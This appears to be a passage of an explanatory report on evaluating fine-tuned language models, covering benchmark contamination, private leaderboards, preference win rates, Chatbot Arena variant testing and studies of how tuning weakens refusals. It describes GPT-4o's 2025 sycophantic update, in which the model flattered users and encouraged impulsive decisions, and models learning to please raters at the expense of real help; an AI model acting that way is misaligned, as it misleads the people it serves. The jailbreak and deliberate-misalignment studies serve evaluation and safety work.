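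Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. The first version of the paper, with 1,250 problems, reported a worst drop of 13 points. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Scale AI sells private tests, so it had a commercial interest in showing that public tests overstate models' abilities. That interest makes the good results for the leading models more credible.

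Memorisation explained only part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more points, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the worst-affected models, which its developers had tuned with a reward model, showed little sign of having seen the test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have passed on the correct reasoning. They also point out that a developer could raise a model's score without any leaked questions, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it.

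Later work broadly supports the suspicion about GSM8K, though not for every model. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that kept GSM8K's problems but changed the numbers. Logic errors rose 6 points for Gemma 2 2B but only about 1 point for GPT-4o. Phi-3 Mini did slightly better with the new numbers, although the Phi family had been among the worst on GSM1k. The familiar wording may have helped it.

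*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a check that flags an item when seeing other problems from the same set makes a model less sure of that item, a possible sign of memorisation. In four small open models, it flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K items, but none in a variant with the same wording and new meanings for the arithmetic operators. The zero is weaker support for the check than it appears, because examples help any model that has to learn new operators.

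Braun notes that a comparison like the one with GSM1k depends on how well the two tests are matched. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Scale AI presents the private score as a more realistic measure of how well a model generalises. But the private tasks come from different software, and nobody matched them for difficulty. Success rates within the benchmark ranged from under 10% on some software projects to over 50% on others, so harder code could account for the whole drop.

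Scale AI had promised to release GSM1k by the end of 2025 and has now posted the problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as *gsm1k*. Anyone can repeat the study, but developers can also train on the questions.

### The SEAL leaderboards

GSM1k became the arithmetic test in the public leaderboards of Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which rank models using private questions. In its announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI said the datasets "can't be gamed" and called itself a third-party evaluator. It also introduced a platform on which clients could test and improve their own models.

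The first rankings covered coding, instruction following, mathematics and languages, with roughly 1,000 items each, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. Outside mathematics, pairs of models answered the same prompts, 50 at a time, and human experts graded which answer was better and by how much. Scale AI chose the experts through interviews and trial tasks with known answers.

A private test can leak while Scale AI is running it. Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so a tester must send them every question through an API, the connection that lets one program use another. The developer can log the questions, work out the answers and train its next model on them. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the tester can download it and run it privately. Zhang and colleagues believed developers don't usually train on such questions, but still kept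 a few spare problems in case GSM1k leaked.

Scale AI's main defence was to let a model enter a ranking, by default, only if its developer had never received that ranking's prompts. Scale AI allowed exceptions for major launches when it thought the risk was low, and promised to show those models in grey with a warning.

Scale AI seems to have used the exceptions at the top of the arithmetic ranking. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI were in the ranking at its launch in May 2024. When Scale AI retired it in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was first and the August version of GPT-4o was second. Both developers had therefore had a chance to see the questions. The new leaders were less than two points ahead of Claude 3 Opus, so any benefit was probably small, but the claim that the ranking "can't be gamed" was too strong.

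SEAL has since grown quickly. Liu (2025), in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, counts 15 new benchmarks and more than 450 published evaluations in 2025. The current site, Scale Labs, combines private datasets with open ones and describes a changed grading process, in which people write the criteria and language models do much of the grading. The problems with model judges in red teaming can therefore arise here too. Users' votes decide a separate ranking, SEAL Showdown.

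The site still states the first-time-only rule and mentions no exceptions, yet Meta's Muse models hold the top three places in its finance ranking. Scale AI may have tested them together, or the rule may not apply to that dataset. Before relying on a SEAL score, a buyer should ask which items were private and what the developer had already seen.

Keeping a test private also can't stop it from becoming too easy. The three leading models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the benchmark's current version, all score above 99%, so the test can show almost no further improvement from tuning.

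### Private questions and a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content is the questions, answers, scoring rule and averaging method. The design covers which ability the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare several existing tests, including SEAL, the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and a face-recognition test by NIST, the US standards institute.

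| Test | Content | Design | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Confidential questions, supervised exams | Detailed specifications, and studies of how well scores predict university grades | The College Board |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | Images withheld from vendors, often even after the test | Published protocols, standard error measures and detailed reports | A government institute with no commercial stake |
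| SEAL | Private datasets and limits on entry | Broad categories and methods published, specifics hidden | A company that also sells training data |

Truong and colleagues rate SEAL's design less open than the face-recognition test's. They also explain that an AI test needs more protection than a school exam because a developer's server receives every question word for word, while a student remembers only a few. They therefore recommend replacing questions regularly and limiting how often any model is given them.

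Truong and colleagues base their case for secrecy partly on economic theory. Developers who know exactly what earns points can work on that and neglect everything else, but if they know only which skills the test covers, it is safer to improve those skills. The paper acknowledges two opposing views. Some researchers want everything public, because any hidden part favours people with inside access, and would deal with contamination by continually adding questions. Others would hide nearly everything and accept that outsiders can't reproduce the results.

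The compromise is sensible, but hiding the scoring rule goes too far. A reader who didn't know how Scale AI extracted the final answers would have misunderstood Claude 3 Opus's jump in arithmetic. A vendor can publish the rule and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret, much as Scale AI did when it first released 50 GSM1k problems.

A bigger difficulty for bundled evaluation is that the owner of a private benchmark can always see the tests. NIST doesn't sell face-recognition software, but Scale AI sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn that this data may share patterns with the tests and give its buyers an artificial advantage. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about vendors that supply both training data and evaluations, though Bansal and Maini, who wrote it, saw no such effect in the SEAL rankings at the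 time.

### Made-to-order benchmarks

A vendor can write a test of one bank's rules for disputing a card payment, which no public benchmark covers. For the bank, that test could be far more useful than a place on a leaderboard. But the score shows how well the bank's AI assistant handles real work only if the questions resemble what customers ask.

The best source is a random sample of real requests, with personal details removed. It should include the awkward ones, such as a message that omits the date or asks about three things at once. If the vendor selects only clear questions, the test will be easier than the real job. The scoring rule has to match the bank's priorities, so a friendly answer with the wrong deadline should fail. The bank can then check the benchmark against results, much as the College Board compares SAT scores with university grades. If answers with high marks don't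 lead to fewer repeat complaints, the benchmark is probably measuring the wrong thing.

Tuning adds another danger. A vendor often starts from a written specification that lists the types of request and describes a good answer to each. If its staff use that document to write both the tuning data and the test, the tuning data will prepare the model for the test, even if the two share no questions and nobody intends to cheat. Zhang and colleagues suspected the same problem with GSM8K, where training data resembled the benchmark, but here the resemblance is close to guaranteed.

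Suppose the bank's specification covers disputes about a single card payment, with the date and amount included. The vendor uses it to write 2,000 preference pairs and 400 test questions. After tuning, the model's test score rises from 60% to 84%. The margins of error are about 5 and 4 points, so the improvement on these questions is real.

Only a quarter of real requests look like this, however. In the rest, customers leave out details, mix several problems together or ask about something else, and the tuned model now tends to offer to open a dispute anyway. Out of 1,000 real requests:

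| Type of request | Number | Starting model handles well | Tuned model handles well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the specification | 250 | 150 (60%) | 210 (84%) |
| Anything else | 750 | 390 (52%) | 330 (44%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 540 (54%) |

The vendor can truthfully report a gain of 24 points, but the bank's customers are no better off overall. If $s$ is the share of real requests that fit the specification, then

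$$\text{real gain} = s \times \text{gain on requests that fit} + (1-s) \times \text{gain on the rest}$$

Here that is $0.25 \times 24 + 0.75 \times (-8) = 0$. For another bank where half of the requests fit, the same tuning would add 8 points.

More questions from the same specification would only make the 24-point figure more precise. Looking for copied questions wouldn't help either, because there are none. Braun describes a stronger check for memorisation: splitting one pool of items at random before training and withholding half. If the tuned model does better on the half it trained on, it has probably memorised some of those items. But here both halves would come from the same specification, so neither would include the requests the tuned model handles worse.

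The bank can avoid the problem by setting aside a random sample of real requests before the vendor starts work and having its own staff grade both models' answers. It should keep the sample away from the vendor's tuning team. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the first test will send the vendor every question, so the bank will need a new sample for the next round.

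## A/B testing as a service: what a preference win rate means

A benchmark needs a scoring rule, and nobody can write a good one for some qualities, such as whether the bank's assistant sounds patient with an anxious customer. An A/B test relies on people's choices or behaviour instead. Vendors use the term for both live tests on real customers and side-by-side comparisons by paid raters.

### Real customers or paid raters

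In a live test, the bank randomly assigns customers to the starting model or the tuned one, then counts what happens after each conversation, such as how many customers complain again within a week. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the model. No other test gives such direct evidence that tuning changed what customers do.

This test takes a lot of customers, though. If 10% of them complain again after using the starting model and the tuned model would cut that to 9%, the bank needs about 13,500 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some of them will get the worse model while the test runs. If complaints fall, the bank still has to find out whether the assistant solved more problems or more customers gave up.

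A side-by-side comparison is cheaper, and the bank can run it before release. In Appen's "A/B Production Arena Testing", raters pick the better answer and score both for helpfulness, accuracy, tone, conciseness and safety. Appen offers to break the results down by raters' demographic group, which could reveal that the overall winner does worse among, say, older people. Appen says the service shows "which model users actually prefer", but the raters aren't missing any money themselves and won't see whether the second payment disappears by Friday. The result is evidence of how answers look to a careful reader, on prompts the vendor chose.

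Adaptive ML's A/B testing is harder to classify. Datadog (2026), which sells monitoring software, announced its purchase of the company on 30 June. In *Datadog acquires Adaptive ML*, Lê-Quôc describes clients evaluating tuned models "against real business outcomes" with model judges and A/B testing. That sounds like a live test, but Lê-Quôc doesn't say whether the platform assigns real users at random, so a buyer should ask.

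TensorZero, a tool for running language models, documents its method more clearly. It divides incoming requests between two versions, then gradually sends more to the version that performs better. This limits how many people get the worse version but leaves less data about it. If the bank assigned each request to a model separately, instead of keeping each customer on one model, a customer who wrote three times might get replies from both, and the bank couldn't tell which one had brought the customer back.

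### From votes to a win rate

The win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons that a model wins. Suppose raters compare the bank's tuned model with its starting model 400 times and prefer the tuned one 220 times. The win rate is 55%, and the margin of error comes from the same formula as for a benchmark score:

$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.049$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 50.1% to 59.9%. The tuned model is probably more popular, but its true lead could be tiny.

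Raters can often declare a tie, and the vendor has to decide how to count it. If a model has 160 wins, 120 losses and 120 ties, its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped, and 40%, which looks like a defeat, if only outright wins count.

The interval is also correct only if the 400 judgements are independent. If four raters judged each of 100 prompts and always agreed with one another, the vendor has only 100 independent results, and the interval widens to roughly 45% to 65%. A report that gives only the number of judgements can therefore overstate how much evidence the test produced.

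### Bradley-Terry and Elo

With many models, comparing every pair becomes expensive, and a plain win rate rewards a model for meeting weak opponents. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

This is the formula behind the reward model, with one strength for each language model instead of one score for each answer. Software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely.

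Leaderboards often present these strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A win rate of $p$ against an opponent corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. The bank's 55% becomes $400 \log_{10}(0.55/0.45)$, or about 35 points, and its confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 70.

| Win rate | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
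| 64% | 100 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a reader can't judge a model's quality from a score of 1,200 without knowing what the other models scored. A model with a 35-point lead still loses 45 of every 100 comparisons against the lower-scoring one, though that lead can look decisive on a leaderboard.

The model can also predict the results of matches that never took place. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the leads add up to about 105 points, so A should beat C about 65% of the time. But raters might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its detail, and C to A for its brevity, and no set of strengths can represent that cycle.

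Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, list two further assumptions. Chains of comparisons must connect all the models, and the results used in the calculation must be an unbiased sample. A developer can break the second by testing several versions and reporting only the best.

### The best of ten equal models

A tuning project usually produces many variants, with different data mixtures or settings, and somebody has to pick one. Suppose the vendor makes ten, all exactly as good as the starting model, and compares each with the starting model 400 times, using fresh prompts for each variant. Every variant's true win rate is 50%, and each measured win rate has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of 2.5 points.

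Let $\Phi(m)$ be the probability that one variant scores less than $m$ standard errors above its true value. The probability that all ten do so is $\Phi(m)^{10}$. Setting this to one half gives

$$\Phi(m) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 1.5$$

So the best of the ten scores 1.54 standard errors too high on average, which is 3.8 points in this example. The vendor can expect to report a win rate of about 54%, or a lead of 27 Elo points, for a model that is no improvement. There is also a 22% chance that at least one variant's confidence interval will lie entirely above 50%, so the vendor could call its win statistically significant.

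This can happen without anyone cheating, but a commercial guarantee can make it more likely. In its Amazon cloud marketplace listing for *Adaptive Engine*, Adaptive ML promises that clients won't pay for its professional services if the model misses benchmarks agreed in advance. That protects the client from an obvious failure, but it also gives the vendor a reason to keep trying variants until one passes.

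The vendor can remove this bias by testing the chosen variant again on new prompts and reporting only the new result. Adding the new votes to the old ones reduces the bias only gradually. After another 400 comparisons, the combined figure would still be about 1.9 points too high on average. A client should ask how many variants the vendor tested, and whether it measured the reported win rate before or after choosing the variant.

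### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about what preference win rates mean concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into Bradley-Terry scores. The site's operator, formerly LMArena, is now called Arena.

Singh and colleagues examined records of two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants under false names and could choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's ranking for image tasks. Google tested ten. The researchers found no such variants from academic labs.

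Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that their trouble getting votes for a Cohere model prompted the investigation.

In March 2025 they also ran an experiment, entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operator. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

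Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. But a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The gap between the two larger candidates is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

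The two sides disagree most about the size of the advantage. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of about 100 points from testing 10 variants; in another, they report about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points for the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

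Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 variants should score about 14 points too high (roughly 2.25 standard errors). A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena regards that as the system working properly, because it helps developers find their best model, but "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters. New votes can correct for luck, but they can't show whether the chosen variant would also suit a bank.

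Arena denied favouritism. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025. It agreed to state the rule on multiple variants explicitly, and said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and permanent publication of every score.

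According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the Llama 4 model that reached second place may have been a version "optimized for conversationality", different from the one the public could use. A bank should check that its vendor delivers the same variant that won the vendor's comparison.

### What a preference leaves out

Appen calls human preference "the ultimate arbiter of production readiness", which is reasonable for tone. Raters' choices are an indirect measure of most other things the bank cares about, and raters can prefer a model for reasons that have little to do with good service.

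Length is a simple example. A long answer can look more thorough than a short one even when the extra sentences add nothing. Suppose the vendor splits the bank's 400 comparisons according to which model wrote more:

| | Comparisons | Tuned model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned answer longer | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Tuned answer shorter | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 400 | 220 | 55% |

The vendor can add length to the Bradley-Terry model:

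$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{1-P(A \text{ wins})} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma L$$

Here A is the tuned model, $L$ is 1 when its answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. The two win rates give $\gamma \approx 0.41$ and $\beta_A - \beta_B = 0$. On this estimate, the tuned model would win half the time against answers of equal length, and its whole lead comes from longer answers. Correcting for length can go too far, because some answers are longer for a good reason, such as including the form the customer needs. The vendor should report both the raw and the corrected win rate.

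Headings, bullet points and bold type can have a similar effect by making an answer look organised before anyone has read it. Flattery is harder to correct for because a program can't count it as easily as words. For example, a customer who wrongly insists that the bank charged them twice may prefer the answer that agrees.

Raters also have no way of noticing some errors. Suppose one answer says that a customer has 60 days to dispute a payment, and the other says 120. Raters who don't have the bank's rules will choose on style, and adding more raters won't change that. Giving raters the rules helps, as does having the bank's staff mark each answer right or wrong before anyone compares style.

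A win rate is an especially poor measure of safety. If the tuned model explained how to get past an identity check in 4 of the 400 comparisons and lost all four, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point. It might not even lose them, because a rater looking for helpfulness could prefer the full explanation to a refusal. When both models give dangerous answers, one of them still wins the comparison.

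### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this mistake with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

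The tuning was part of the cause. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, and for this update the company added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before release, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users in a live A/B test. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and how they used the product. The results suggested people liked the model. The model also did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

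Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were less happy. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. Nobody formally reported sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Despite the unease of a few testers, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

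By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not working as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

Adding more users to the A/B test would probably have only confirmed more precisely that people liked the model, but a longer test might have helped. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who is praised for a bad business plan may rate the response highly and regret it a month later.

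OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release. It said it would block a release on expert judgement even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and clearer notes on each update's known limitations. These changes are sensible, and a client can ask a vendor for something similar. Someone who knows the business should talk to the tuned model at length and have the authority to stop the release whatever the win rate.

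OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings as one of the rewards in training and one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of helping them would therefore do well on both.

### SEAL Showdown and the business of votes

Companies that collect votes also have commercial reasons to pass them on to model developers. Scale AI launched a rival to Chatbot Arena in September 2025. According to *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025), the votes come from contributors to Outlier, Scale AI's platform for recruiting people for data work. Contributors can use leading models for free in an app called Playground, which occasionally shows them two answers and asks which is better. They can skip the question or opt out of voting. Voting is unpaid, and the incentive is free access to the models, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System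 to Rival LMArena* (2025).

SEAL Showdown differs from both tests that vendors usually sell. Its voters compare answers to questions they asked for their own purposes, which is an advantage over paid raters working through a list of prompts. But their votes are still stated preferences, and nobody measures what they do with the answers.

Scale AI knows each contributor's country, language, age, education and profession, so it can rank models for particular groups. Gu reports that at launch ChatGPT led among people aged 30 to 50 but tied with Claude among those under 30, and that Gemini did worse with English speakers than with people who used other languages. These differences are a good reason not to rely on a single overall score.

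Gu presents the voters, who come from more than 100 countries, as more representative than the hobbyists on other leaderboards. They are varied, but they also signed up to do data work for AI companies. Unlike an ordinary bank customer, many of them may have spent months learning what model developers count as a good answer.

To stop developers from tuning towards the ranking, Scale AI promises not to sell, license or share data from the same source as the live leaderboard if it is less than 60 days old. It can still sell older votes, which would probably remain useful for such tuning because people's taste in answers is unlikely to change much in two months.

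Arena, which runs a public AI leaderboard, also sells evaluations. LMArena's *New Product* announced a paid service in September 2025 that gives developers and other companies detailed evaluations based on its community's votes, samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), but it could fall just as quickly because customers pay for what they use.

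Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests, and to keep the public leaderboard free. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told reporters that the company competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, which supply human data for tuning. This suggests that developers buy evaluations from Arena for much the same purpose as they buy preference data. The company's press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, states that customers use the evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences".

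### Graded on the training target

The Decoder reports that the operators defend this arrangement by saying it is "a positive thing" if early testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences. That is true to the extent that those preferences are a good guide. But when a developer both tunes and tests a model on preferences, the test measures how well the model meets its training target.

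RLHF fits the Bradley-Terry formula to raters' choices and tunes the assistant towards answers they are likely to prefer. A side-by-side comparison then collects more choices of the same kind and fits the same formula to them. If the tuned model wins on new prompts, the vendor has shown that the assistant learned what raters like and can apply it to questions it hasn't seen. This is worth checking because tuning can fail, and it is the main thing to check when the client only wanted a friendlier tone.

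The test can't reveal mistakes that raters make during both tuning and testing. Suppose raters prefer answers that promise a refund by a definite date, although the bank can't guarantee one. The assistant learns from their choices in the tuning data to promise dates, and its win rate goes up when raters choose those answers again in the test. Hiring different raters for the test removes any advantage from having learned one group's habits, but new raters who don't know the bank's refund process will probably make the same mistake.

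Singh and colleagues found that training a model on data resembling a preference test can double its score on that test while improving it little on other tasks. They fine-tuned a model with varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would raise a score on Chatbot Arena itself.

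A live A/B test has the same weakness if it counts the behaviour that the tuning rewarded. Suppose the bank tuned its assistant on which drafts its employees accepted, as Index Ventures says Adaptive ML's clients can. If the live test then counted accepted drafts, the tuned model could win by writing drafts that busy staff approve without reading closely. The bank would learn more by counting something it hadn't used in training, such as how many accepted drafts staff later had to correct.

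## What these tests find and miss in a fine-tuned model

A client usually pays for tuning to change one thing, such as an assistant's tone, and the vendor's tests usually measure that change. But tuning can also change other behaviour. The best-documented side effect is that a model starts answering harmful requests it used to refuse, even when the tuning data contain nothing harmful.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

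In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

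*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for how harmless fine-tuning data can make a model less safe. A model with safety training sometimes refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If the fine-tuning data pair that request with a helpful answer, the model learns to answer where it would have refused. Fine-tuning on harmful data causes the same change, but on harmful requests. The danger depends on whether the model learns a narrow exception or becomes less likely to refuse requests in general.

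The team tested this by adding alarming keywords to harmless instructions, keeping the original harmless answers, and tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting data. They then gave each tuned model 520 harmful requests.

| Keywords added to each training request | Training requests the starting model refused | Harmful requests the tuned model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Four, at the start | 100% | 17% |
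| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, scattered | 91% | 69% |
| One, scattered | 33% | 11% |

When the keywords always appeared in the same place, the model could learn to ignore words there and otherwise keep refusing. Scattering the keywords prevented this. One scattered keyword rarely caused a refusal even before training, so training had few refusals to undo. Each row comes from a single training run, so only the large differences mean much. In these experiments, harmless data that had not been altered to provoke refusals weakened safety only modestly.

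A bank could easily order the dangerous kind of tuning. Suppose its assistant refuses to answer "How do I kill a standing order?" or "What can a thief do with my card number?" The vendor collects preference pairs that rank a helpful answer above a refusal. Each pair is sensible, but together they may teach the model to stop refusing requests that sound alarming. Before tuning, the vendor can run the starting model on the training prompts and count the refusals. A high count is a reason to test the tuned model's refusals more thoroughly, although the count alone doesn't predict the damage, as the table shows.

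A model's safety can also deteriorate late in tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a safety score while tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly. The score fell from about 5 to 4 while the model was changing fastest, then dropped below 1 as the changes slowed. A vendor that tests an early version and delivers a later one could miss most of a drop like this.

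### Preference tuning can push either way

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. With DPO, the effect should depend on which answers the raters preferred. Training should strengthen refusals if raters preferred them for harmful requests, but could weaken them if raters preferred long, helpful answers.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a large loss from ordinary DPO. They copied a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining the copies on different text. One copy was trained on general web pages, and another on harmful requests with bad draft answers and critiques of them. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning, including examples of refusals, after which they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions.

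DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then cut the first model's refusal rate by 32 points and the second's by 24. On one set of unsafe prompts, the rates fell by 52 and 36 points. A similar gap appeared in a second family of models, and when reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task replaced DPO. Both copies learned the arithmetic task equally well, but the one trained on web pages lost far more of its refusals. The last stretch of pretraining had almost no effect when it was a tiny share of the whole, so it may matter less for large commercial models.

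A vendor therefore can't assume that two clients' models will react alike to tuning just because they passed the same tests beforehand, or infer how a tuned model will behave by testing only the starting model.

It is less clear whether DPO is riskier than supervised tuning. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods on the same harmless subjects and attacked the resulting models with five jailbreaks. They report little difference between methods after short training. After longer training, attack success rates rose most steeply with supervised tuning and DPO. ORPO, which combines example-copying with a preference term, resisted the attacks best.

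The methods differ less when results are averaged across all training lengths. On arithmetic data, the attack success rate was 8.5% for supervised tuning and 9.1% for DPO, each with a margin of error of more than a percentage point. ORPO scored 6.8%. A method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point scored 11.5%, the worst of the six, although the paper describes it as protective. These averages give a client no safety reason to prefer supervised tuning to DPO, though they could hide a gap that appears only late in training. The DPO pairs also included unsafe answers among the rejected ones. A bank's pairs about tone would probably contain none, so its model might lose more of its resistance to attacks.

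Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, studied deliberate damage instead. They trained four open models on dangerous questions with dangerous answers, then tried to repair them. Supervised tuning on as few as 13 examples seriously weakened two of the models. ORPO did the most damage overall. The paper ranks DPO among the moderately damaging methods in one passage but calls it largely ineffective in another. DPO repaired the models best overall, though it made them somewhat less useful.

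ORPO was thus the most protective method when unsafe answers were labeled as rejected in the pairs, and the most damaging when they were labeled as preferred. This suggests that the content of the pairs matters more than the choice of method. A client should ask how many of its pairs involve a harmful request, and how many of those have a refusal as the preferred answer. It should also retest after any repair, because extra safety training made some versions of Gemma 2 less safe.

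### The same recipe with different scores

Researchers often tune a model once and test it once, because each run costs money. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council examined how much the result depends on chance. They tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and on Alpaca. Neither dataset included questions about safety. The team cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples to match the size of Dolly.

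The team tuned each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data, and the team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass. That produced 100 checkpoints, and a control experiment added 50 more.

The test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, including insults, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. A judge model classified each answer by whether it gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of answers that did, so lower is better.

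Tuning raised the score substantially for both models on both datasets. The increase varied with the seed, most of all for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the score could be 0.73 or 0.82. Someone who ran only one seed would not have seen this variation.

The same checkpoint could also score differently from one run to the next at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to the answers. The scores of tuned models generally varied more than those of the starting models. Llama's average score was always higher at 0.7 than at zero, where the model gives its most probable answer, but temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. A vendor should therefore test at the settings customers will use.

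In a control experiment, the team tested whether tuning itself makes a model more harmful, whatever the data. They had Llama generate its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then tuned it on those answers. Harmfulness rose far less than with the datasets' original answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. New content or style in the answers therefore seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness.

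The team also tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its harmfulness score fell. OpenAI's log showed that the company checked the tuned model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that there were further safeguards. A result from a small open model may therefore not apply to a commercial tuning service.

The study was also limited to one benchmark, in English, and used no preference tuning. The paper describes Llama and Mistral as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions. If the team used those, part of the rise in harmfulness may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. The differences between seeds would still be a reason not to rely on a single run.

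### How many runs a vendor needs

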